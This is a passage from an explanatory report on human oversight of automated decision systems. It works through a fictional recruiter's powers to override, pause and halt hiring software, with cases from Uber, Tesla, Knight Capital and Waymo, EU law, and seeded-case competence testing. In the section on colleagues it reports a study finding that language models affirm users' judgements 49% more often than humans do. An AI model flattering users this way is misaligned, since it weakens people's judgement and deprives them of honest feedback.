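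Operators are not blamed for every failure of an automated system. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operators' only sign of the overdoses was patients' reports of pain, and press coverage blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident.

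Wrong rejections also come to light slowly, so an outsider who discovers the 45 is likely to blame the employer or the software company. The recruiter is at greater risk of blame from within the employer. When a manager asks why a good applicant was rejected, the file shows Keller's name but not that of the person who set her hours.

### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object, so it could not predict her path.

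Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for a second, partly to give the driver a chance to act. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

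Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyers argued that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone and that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone.

Uber did not face criminal charges. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

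The NTSB's job was to explain the crash, and by law it does not assign fault. It gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against automation complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and the state's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman was harsher on Uber. The safety magazine ISHN quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

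Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this ranking. He thinks the NTSB rightly stressed that drivers inevitably lose vigilance on a route they have completed dozens of times without trouble, and he finds it inexplicable that the agency still named the driver as the cause. The NTSB's report supports much of his case. It describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and the agency found that Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings.

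Elish's concept fits the criminal case well, since prosecutors charged only the person nearest the crash. It fits the facts less well, because Vasquez could see the road and had working brakes, which gave her more control than a Therac-25 operator had. She failed at a task she could have performed that night, but Uber had designed a job at which some driver was likely to fail eventually, and her guilt does not reduce Uber's share of the responsibility.

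### The Tesla verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

*Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (Condon and Fischer, 2025) describes the trial that followed. McGee testified that he had "trusted the technology too much" and had expected the car to brake. The victims' lawyer accepted that McGee was negligent, but argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had failed to switch it off when they showed signs of distraction. Tesla's lawyer replied that the company tells drivers to watch the road, and that the dropped phone was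 the only cause of the crash.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee was not a defendant. Before the trial, the judge had ruled that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

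The verdict may be overturned. The trial judge upheld it in a decision made public in February 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026), but Tesla has appealed. Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the company asked the appeals court in November to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash. Kang (2026) describes in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* an earlier filing in which a manufacturers' association argued that the verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

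This jury did not put all the blame on the driver, even though he had nearly volunteered to take it. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the company's "blame the driver" strategy may no longer work with juries. But one verdict under appeal is weak evidence, and Condon and Fischer note that many similar cases against Tesla ended in dismissal or settlement. McGee was also a customer relying on a product, whereas a recruiter works for the company that might blame her, and that company writes her job description and keeps the records.

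### Whether blame keeps overseers alert

There is a serious case for holding individuals responsible. At Vasquez's sentencing, the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. If overseers can always blame the system around them, they may have little reason to resist boredom, and the people they are supposed to protect will suffer for it.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people monitoring an automated system made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the hiring research described earlier, however, reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. A possible explanation is that people can ignore a reminder without consequence, whereas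 someone who expects to justify their decisions has a reason to check them.

Uber's experience suggests that penalties do little without supervision. Its drivers knew that using a phone at the wheel could get them fired. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. It probably missed others, since it seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Uber had never reprimanded Vasquez, and it rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

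This is a reason for the employer to hold Keller to account for things she controls, such as whether she opened the files and reported the surge in rejected drivers. Someone has to check these regularly and discuss them with her. Punishing her for every wrong rejection that gets through would be unfair, because even attentive reviewers miss many errors. It would also teach her to override anything doubtful, or to avoid the job. The HR director should be held to account in the same way for Keller's hours and workload.

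### The people around the overseer

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on one person's work with a machine. She draws on research in fields such as radiology and policing, which treats expertise as something professionals build through dealing with others and cannot simply carry into a new workplace. A designation record can give the impression that one person oversees a machine alone, without these relationships.

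Banks first considers how people consult their colleagues. A recruiter who is unsure about a file might once have asked a colleague, but a score of 2 out of 5 looks so definite that she may not bother. If she asks a chatbot instead, it will probably agree with her. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. People who get used to this agreement may become less willing to hear criticism from colleagues.

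Banks then turns to developers, who often don't know how the work is done, while the people doing it don't know why the system behaves as it does. If Keller can call an engineer at the software company, she may learn in ten minutes that the software misreads a certain kind of driving licence. Without that contact, she would correct the same error every week. Banks also includes the overseer's relationship with the people affected by the decisions. Applicants can explain gaps and oddities in a file that neither the software nor the recruiter can interpret.

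Banks offers a theory without measurements, but the Uber case gives it some support. The NTSB regarded the second person in the car as an extra observer and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. Uber encouraged its drivers to report one another's violations, but nobody ever reported Vasquez. After Uber removed the second person, no colleague was in the car to see what she was doing.

The employer could act on this with little effort. The four recruiters could spend half an hour a week on files they found difficult, the owner could give them a named contact at the software company, and applicants' complaints could go to both the overseer and the legal department. But involving more people could bring back the confusion of that Monday, when each recruiter assumed that another had reported the fault. Keller can ask anyone about a driving application, but she should still be the one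 to decide whether to report a fault or halt the screening for those jobs.

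## Authority to override, pause and stop

Maria Keller's designation record allows her to halt the screening of driving and warehouse applications without asking anyone first. Her ability to do so during another faulty update depends on four conditions. She needs permission, and her colleagues need to know she has it. She needs a working control that also stops the letters waiting in the mailing software. She needs enough time to notice the fault and act before those letters go out. She also needs to know that nobody will punish her for halting the software, even if the software turns out to have been right.

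The EDPS checklist recommends stating the power to override in the overseer's task description. It also recommends formal "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factories where any worker can stop the assembly line. Overseers could then halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. Suspicion is the right threshold because the letters may go out before anyone can prove that an update is faulty.

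Overseers with expertise still need the authority to intervene. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

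### Changing one decision, pausing a function, halting the system

Disregarding, overriding or reversing an output changes the result for one applicant. The draft European standard has a separate heading for each of these actions and another for bringing the system to a safe state, according to DIN's contents page. Pausing a function affects a group of applicants, for example when the employer stops screening applications for driving jobs but keeps screening the rest. Halting the system stops the screening for everyone.

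The overseer should be able to change a single decision without approval. She has read the file, and a manager who had to approve a hundred overrides a week would soon ask her to make fewer. Reversing a past decision is harder because she needs something to offer the applicant, such as an interview if the vacancy is still open.

To pause a function, the overseer needs evidence of a pattern, which she should be able to see in minutes. For example, she could pause it because the software has rejected more than nine in ten applicants for a job. The ground should not be that an update is faulty, because she would then have to diagnose the fault before she could act.

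A full halt is for faults that nobody can confine to one type of job. Any overseer should be able to order one, but the HR director should decide in writing within a working day whether the halt continues. If the director doesn't decide, the software stays off. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and the owner, who is under pressure to fill vacancies, should not be able to restart the software alone.

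For the employer, an authority table might look like this:

| Intervention | Who may do it | Grounds | Pending cases | People already affected | The work meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | Overseer for that job | The output is unreliable or makes no sense | The letter waits until she has read the file | None yet | She judges the file herself |
| Override an output | Overseer for that job | The applicant meets the criteria | An invitation replaces the letter | None yet | Continues |
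| Reverse an output | Overseer for that job | A wrong letter has gone out | The application reopens | A correction and an interview, or an explanation if the job has gone | Continues |
| Pause screening for one type of job | Overseer for that job, or her deputy | More than nine in ten rejected, or the same error in three files in a day | All letters for those jobs wait, including approved ones | Recruiters recheck rejections since the last update | Recruiters read those applications by hand |
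| Halt all screening | Any overseer, the owner or the HR director | A fault that nobody can confine to one type of job, or a suspected breach of the law | All letters wait | Recruiters recheck rejections for every job | Recruiters read everything by hand, urgent vacancies first |
| Restart | HR director, with the head of compliance's agreement | Someone has found the cause and tested the correction | The corrected software screens the waiting files again | Everyone wrongly rejected has heard from the employer | Returns to normal |

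A halt protects only applicants whose rejection letters have not gone out, so employers can easily neglect the people already affected. To find those people, the employer has to know which version of the software rejected each applicant. Software that sorts applicants' files is simpler to halt than an AI agent, which may be halfway through a series of actions.

### When the AI Act requires a halt

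Once the AI Act's duties for deployers apply, Article 26(5) will require the employer to suspend use of the software if the employer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, to health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer will also have to inform the provider or distributor without undue delay, along with the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

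"Reason to consider" and "may" set a low threshold. One wrong rejection would probably not meet it, but evidence that the software rejects women with career breaks more often than similar men probably would, because equal treatment is a fundamental right.

The employer has a separate duty to report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the Act's incident-reporting rules for providers apply to the employer, adapted as necessary.

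The text of the article on the European Commission's website does not specify who inside the company decides to suspend use, or when use may resume. It requires the deployer to suspend "the use of that system", so an employer that paused only the driving jobs would be taking a legal risk unless the fault clearly lay in those jobs. The duty also falls on the employer, not Keller. If her report of a discriminatory pattern goes unread for two weeks, an authority could well argue that the employer had reason to act from the first day. She therefore needs to be able to contact whoever sends the notification directly.

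### Protection for the person who intervenes

Article 26 requires authority and support for overseers but does not mention reprisals. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further. It covers companies that organise paid work through apps or websites, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. It protects both employees and self-employed workers from the misuse of automated management.

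Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people to oversee automated decisions effectively. Those people need the competence, training and authority for the job, "including for overriding automated decisions". The directive protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or stopping its use. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

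The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect, and the worker can then ask for a review. The platform must reply within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. These deadlines are poorly coordinated, because the correction can be due before the reply. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March but the reply is not due until 24 March.

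The protection for overseers also has a weakness. When a platform worker shows facts suggesting that they were dismissed for using their rights, the platform must normally prove that it had another reason. The directive contains no such rule for overseers, so an overseer dismissed for "low productivity" a month after a run of overrides may find the dismissal hard to challenge.

The protection does not exist yet in most of the EU. A directive works through national laws, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) reported that all but four had missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026)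 lists Lithuania as the fourth and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed most governments had not notified the Commission of their measures.

The Commission can take late governments to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay over the whistle-blower directive. In the meantime, an overseer at a private platform in Germany generally cannot rely on the platform work directive against her employer. Keller could not rely on it in any country, because her employer is not a platform. Her employer can make the same promise by adding a line to her designation record.

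### How overseers lose their authority

Overseers who have the authority to override a system can still find it easier to agree with it. The British Home Office uses a tool, IPIC, that recommends immigration cases for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents obtained after a year of freedom of information requests, reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Officials also have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one.

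In an ICO decision notice, the Home Office explains that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and that it sets no targets for how many they accept. Privacy International replies that officials face heavy caseloads and other targets, which could push them towards the quicker option. Neither argument shows how often officials accept a recommendation they doubt, but the design makes it less work to accept a recommendation than to reject it.

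At the rates from the teaching-video experiment, a recruiter who reviews 50 files a day would override the system on about six of them. If each override requires a written reason that takes three minutes, she loses 18 minutes a day, enough time to read three more files. A colleague who always agrees with the system doesn't lose that time and looks more productive.

Abolishing the written reasons for overrides would be a mistake, because the software company needs them to correct its product and they can reveal a recruiter's own prejudices. The employer could instead ask for reasons for agreements as well as overrides. At a minute each, giving a reason for every agreement would take the four recruiters about 13 hours a week, but doing so for a random one in ten would take 80 minutes. The EDPS checklist is also slightly uneven, since it recommends recording and analysing every override but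 only a sample of decisions in general.

Performance targets and pressure from managers can keep staff from using their authority to override a system. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors.

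The EDPS observes that overseers may also hold back from overriding a system for fear that its recommendation could later prove correct. This problem is worse in hiring, because an overseer who wrongly overrides a rejection sends a weak candidate to an interview, where everyone sees the mistake, while nobody hears again about an applicant who was wrongly rejected. A manager who wants honest decisions has to look for both kinds of error.

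Finally, nobody will halt software that the organisation cannot work without. If Keller's employer halts the screening, its recruiters will have no rejections to check and can spend their 100 hours a week reading applications. At six minutes each, they would read 1,000 of the 1,200 and leave 200 waiting, which the employer could tolerate for a week or two. If it had kept only one reviewer, with 25 hours, 950 would wait, and everyone would know that halting the software meant halting recruitment.

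### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading has produced much faster failures. One was at Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The software that failed was an order router, not AI, but stopping it posed the same difficulty. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American markets regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

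In July 2012 a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August new orders activated the old code, and it kept sending orders without counting how many shares Knight had already traded. In 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

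Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to any control that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

Knight's technicians then tried to find the fault before stopping the router. This is natural for engineers, but the router went on trading, and every minute of diagnosis added to the losses. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the losses worse. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router and had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

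Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule. That rule already required brokers to have suitable controls, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about them less than five months before the failure. In its reviews, Knight had largely checked that existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

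### The kill function in European trading rules

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every exchange they use. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, behind each order, which lets them cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling all the others.

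A kill function cannot undo completed trades. If Knight Capital had used one two minutes after the market opened, it would still have owned whatever it had bought by then. Firms therefore also need a policy on when to use the kill function and a plan for the orders and positions that remain. They must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market, and they must review and test these arrangements every year.

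While a firm is trading, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk control function must both monitor trading in real time. The risk control function does not answer to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. Alerts must reach both within five seconds of the event. Compliance staff must either have the kill function themselves or be able at all times to contact someone who has it. Firms must also test their emergency contacts, including those for nights and weekends.

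The regulation also requires a trading system to disable itself if an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, and to stay disabled until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The stop is automatic because people react too slowly, but someone has to check that the cause has gone before the system restarts. A limit like this would probably have cut Knight's losses sharply, because its router was repeating orders that it had already filled.

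The employer can copy much of this cheaply. If it sets the automatic limit of nine rejections in ten, it can allow only the people named in the authority table to restart the software after a stop. The alert could go to the head of compliance as well as Keller, so that someone outside recruitment sees it. The employer doesn't need five-second alerts, though, because it holds its letters for two days.

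### Waymo's partial stop

A pause can be much narrower than a full shutdown. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its other markets the same day. Waymo kept offering rides on city streets.

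This was possible because freeway driving is a separate function, and the cars can usually reach the same places on other roads, although more slowly. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* reports that the pause affected five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, and quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who expected airport trips to be the biggest loss. According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so the regulator acted on near misses.

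Restarting the service was harder than pausing it. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo had already paused freeway service voluntarily in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July. Those measures evidently did not fix the problem. This time, California requires Waymo to show that its corrective actions work before the cars return to the state's freeways.

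Meanwhile, Waymo can test on freeways outside California with a specialist behind the wheel. Similarly, the employer could have the corrected software screen applications in the background while recruiters make the decisions, then compare its results with theirs before restarting it.

### Rehearsing a stop

The employer can test its authority table with a drill. The EDPS recommends injecting simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided the test harms nobody and does not impair the operators' work.

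For the screening software, the owner could add 40 fictitious applications for a driving job, ten of them from clearly qualified people, and make a test version reject them all. The letters would go to an internal address. Keller would know that drills happen but not when. An invented result might look like this:

| Interval | What it tests | Working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fault begins to first alert | Monitoring | 2 |
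| Alert to someone reading it | Attention and staffing | 3 |
| Reading the alert to deciding to pause | Permission and confidence | 4 |
| Decision to the last letter stopping | The control itself | 1 |
| Pause to a complete list of affected applicants | Logs | 5 |
| Pause to the first application read by hand | Manual fallback | 2 |

The first four intervals add up to ten hours. Letters wait two working days, or 16 hours, so no wrong letter would have gone out in this drill. The longest delay before the pause was the four hours between Keller reading the alert and acting on it. If she spent that time trying to reach the owner for permission to pause the software, faster alerts would not help much. Her managers need to tell her clearly that she can act without asking.

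An announced drill can test the control and the fallback, but not whether anyone notices the fault. The employer should run some drills without warning, including one when Keller is away and her deputy has to act. Everyone should treat an alarm as real until the pause is complete, because otherwise a real fault may be mistaken for a drill. Drills should also include the restart, since an employer that has never practised restarting may be reluctant to stop the system.

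### The cost of needless stops

A needless pause of the screening software costs little, which matters because managers may fear that an overseer with this much power will use it too often. If driving jobs bring in 30 applications a day, the overseer normally checks 22 or 23 recommended rejections, which takes two and a quarter hours. During a pause she reads all 30, which takes three hours. A day's pause therefore adds 45 minutes of work, which costs €30 at the earlier rate of €4 for six minutes.

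If the fault is real and the software is rejecting everyone, each day of waiting endangers the seven or eight applicants it would normally have passed. At the earlier figure of €200 for a wrong decision, that is a loss of about €1,500. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *C* the cost of pausing and *H* the loss from not pausing. Pausing is worthwhile if

*p* > *C*/*H*

which here is 30/1,500, or 2%. If recruiters would have caught half the wrong rejections anyway, the threshold rises to 4%. Keller should therefore pause the software even when she thinks there is only a one-in-twenty chance that something is wrong.

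Stopping a system that protects people can do more harm than leaving it running. Billy Riggs, a researcher cited by WFTV, says driverless cars remain safer than human drivers. If he is right, some passengers who switched to ordinary taxis in November may have been at greater risk, although workers in the construction zones were at less risk. An overseer in such a setting needs a higher threshold for stopping the system, or a way to pause only some of its functions.

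Frequent false alarms also lead people to stop taking alarms seriously, which the formula leaves out. If one alert causes most of the needless pauses, the owner should adjust the alert. But a manager who finds that nine of Keller's last ten pauses were needless has no reason to reprimand her. With a threshold of 4%, most justified pauses will turn out to have been needless, and an overseer who has never ordered a needless pause is probably waiting too long.

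## Showing that overseers are competent

Maria Keller can pause the screening if she suspects a problem and overturn any rejection for driving and warehouse jobs, but these powers help applicants only if she can tell wrong rejections from right ones. Article 26(2) of the AI Act will require the employer to choose someone with the "necessary" competence, but it doesn't specify how to measure it. The employer has to test her rather than rely on her job title, because experiments have shown that qualified people miss many of an AI system's errors.

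### What an overseer has to know and be able to do

An overseer needs to know the field in which the AI is used. A recruiter has to recognise whether an applicant meets the criteria for a driving job, a radiologist has to recognise a tumour, and a loan officer has to know what makes a borrower likely to repay. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, the European endoscopy society's training plan by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, says doctors should be competent without AI before they use it. It acknowledges that no study directly supports this order. The reasoning is still hard to dispute, because someone who cannot judge a case can only rely on the AI's answer.

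An overseer also needs to know how their particular system fails. Keller should know that the software misreads scanned CVs, and a loan officer should know if a credit model was trained on data from few self-employed people. Much of this knowledge has to come from the provider, which may not have it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that when a hiring system is built on another company's language model, technical information may not reach the software company, which would leave the employer less able to oversee the system. Recruiters therefore have to add the failures they discover to whatever list the provider supplies.

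The remaining requirements are resisting automation bias and knowing the intervention procedure. Keller should be able to form her own view of a file before the recommendation sways her, and to override, pause and report without looking up how. In a study by Faas and colleagues, the domain experts who oversaw an AI grader also wanted to understand their role and responsibilities clearly.

### Why a certificate is weak evidence

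A course certificate, including one from the AI literacy training that many employers offer because of Article 4, shows that someone attended. Even long practice can be a poor sign of ability. *Innovations in Advanced Endoscopic Resection of Early Upper Gastrointestinal Cancer* notes that surgeons may complete the usual minimum of 30 to 80 procedures without becoming precise enough to operate safely alone. Training schemes in that field have begun to assess results, such as complication rates, as well as the number of procedures.

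The employer can collect five kinds of evidence about Keller, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | In the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Course completion | Keller attended a day's training | Whether she learned anything |
| Knowledge test | She can list the software's known failures | Whether she notices one in a file |
| Supervised practice | A senior colleague watches her review 50 files | How she works alone, and how many errors both of them missed |
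| Seeded cases | She reviews files that include known errors | Whether real errors are harder to spot |
| Real cases, later checked | Someone rereads rejections she approved | Little, if the checker is reliable |

Quicker tests of competence are still useful. A ten-minute quiz will show if a recruiter doesn't know how to pause the software, and an employer can act on that result without statistical analysis.

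Checking real cases gives the best evidence but takes a long time, because errors are rare. Similarly, according to *Look how far we have come*, mammography screening finds about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women in rich countries, so audits can take several years to show whether a reader meets national standards. Planting errors makes the test much shorter. To see how Keller handled 92 real errors, someone would have to reread about 1,840 of her files at a rate of one error in 20 files, which would take 184 hours.

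### How a seeded-case test works

A seeded case contains a known error, and the overseer doesn't know which cases these are. For the screening software, a test could run as follows:

1. The head of compliance collects wrong rejections that earlier checks uncovered and writes fictitious applications with the same problems, such as a driving licence on a badly scanned page.
2. Two experienced recruiters who won't take the test judge each application without seeing the software's recommendation. The head of compliance keeps only those on which they agree, so that Keller doesn't lose marks for a reasonable difference of opinion.
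3. The head of compliance adds applications that the software was right to reject.
4. Keller reviews the files on her usual screen, with the software's recommendations and about six minutes for each.
5. The head of compliance calculates her hit rate from the planted errors and her false-alarm rate from the correct rejections.
6. Keller sees the answers and discusses her mistakes with a colleague.

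The result will probably overstate the overseer's competence, because the planted errors resemble ones that somebody has already found, and removing the disputed files also takes out many of the hardest ones.

Luck also has a large effect on the score in a short test. If Keller catches 8 of 20 planted errors, her measured hit rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. She would have had only a 2.5% chance of catching eight or more if her true hit rate were 19%, and the same chance of catching eight or fewer if it were 64%. A colleague who catches 12 of 20 has an interval from 36% to 81%, which overlaps too much with Keller's for the employer to conclude that the colleague is better.

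The number of planted errors needed for a margin of *m* on either side is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the hit rate. With a hit rate of 40% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is about 92. A margin of 5 points takes four times as many.

A short test can still show that someone isn't good enough. Suppose the employer requires a hit rate of at least 70%, which would let 13 or 14 of the week's 45 wrong rejections through. Keller's 8 out of 20 fails, because even the top of her interval is below 70%. If she had caught 15, her interval would run from 51% to 91%, which includes 70%, so the employer would need to test her on more cases.

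When a recruiter retakes the test after failing, her new results should be added to her earlier ones. If each attempt is scored separately and the pass mark is 14 out of 20, someone who really catches 60% of errors has a 25% chance of passing the first time, but a 58% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

The hit rate also needs the false-alarm rate beside it. In Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, a study of airport baggage screeners, some screeners almost never raised an alarm when there was no planted threat, while one did so for 19% of bags. The researchers therefore prefer measures that combine the two rates, such as

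*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A recruiter with a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a *d*′ of about 1.1, and so does one with rates of 70% and 27%. They are equally good at telling right rejections from wrong ones, but one objects more readily. That recruiter would catch about 12 more of the 45 errors each week, at the cost of about 145 more unnecessary interviews.

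### Keeping test cases away from real applicants

The employer should never plant an error by changing the recommendation for a real applicant, because that applicant would lose an interview if Keller missed the error. The planted files should belong to fictitious applicants and carry a mark that the mailing software can read but Keller cannot see, so that no letter goes out and the coordinator doesn't hold an interview slot. The employer should also keep these files out of its hiring statistics and any data the software company uses for training.

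Test files also take time away from real ones. Keller averages about 45 real files a day and has a limit of 50. One planted error and one planted correct rejection a day would fit within that limit and take 12 minutes. After about 18 weeks, the employer would have 92 of each. The employer should suspend the test in busy weeks. Recruiters should know that such tests happen and how the employer will use the results.

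### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded cases for decades, through a technology called threat image projection. It occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, so the passenger's belongings still get a full check.

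In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They calculated the reliability of the screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. If the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough grouping. For scores with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

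Reliability rose with the number of images much as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

so doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises it to 0.82.

The test became less informative over time because average hit rates rose above 90%, which left little room to distinguish between screeners. In the last six months, measuring hit rates with a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images per screener, and about 82% of screeners had seen fewer. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the pictures, and it is unclear from the data which happened. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when average hit rates approach 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger had also found that a library of easy images could not reliably rank screeners even after seven months,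 whereas a harder set used for checked baggage ranked them much more reliably after one month.

The scores do predict performance against real objects. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who were better at finding planted images were also more likely to pass the covert tests, though hit rates there were lower, at 79% on average. One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger investigated this problem with security officers in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Similarly, recruiters tested with fictitious applicants would soon learn to recognise them if all their CVs followed the same template.

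### Test sets for mammogram readers

Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that tests them away from their daily work on a set of 60 cases twice a year. The sets contain many more cancers than ordinary screening does, along with normal and benign cases, so they measure false alarms as well as cancers correctly identified.

*Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the test scores of 447 readers with their results from three years of real screening. Readers who found many cancers in practice had significantly higher test scores than readers who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women. This supports using the tests to identify weak readers, although a difference between groups doesn't mean a score accurately predicts one person's work.

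The tests also reveal differences between qualified people that their qualifications alone would not show. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) reports that 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers in a set of cases, while 726 more experienced readers found 86% in the same set.

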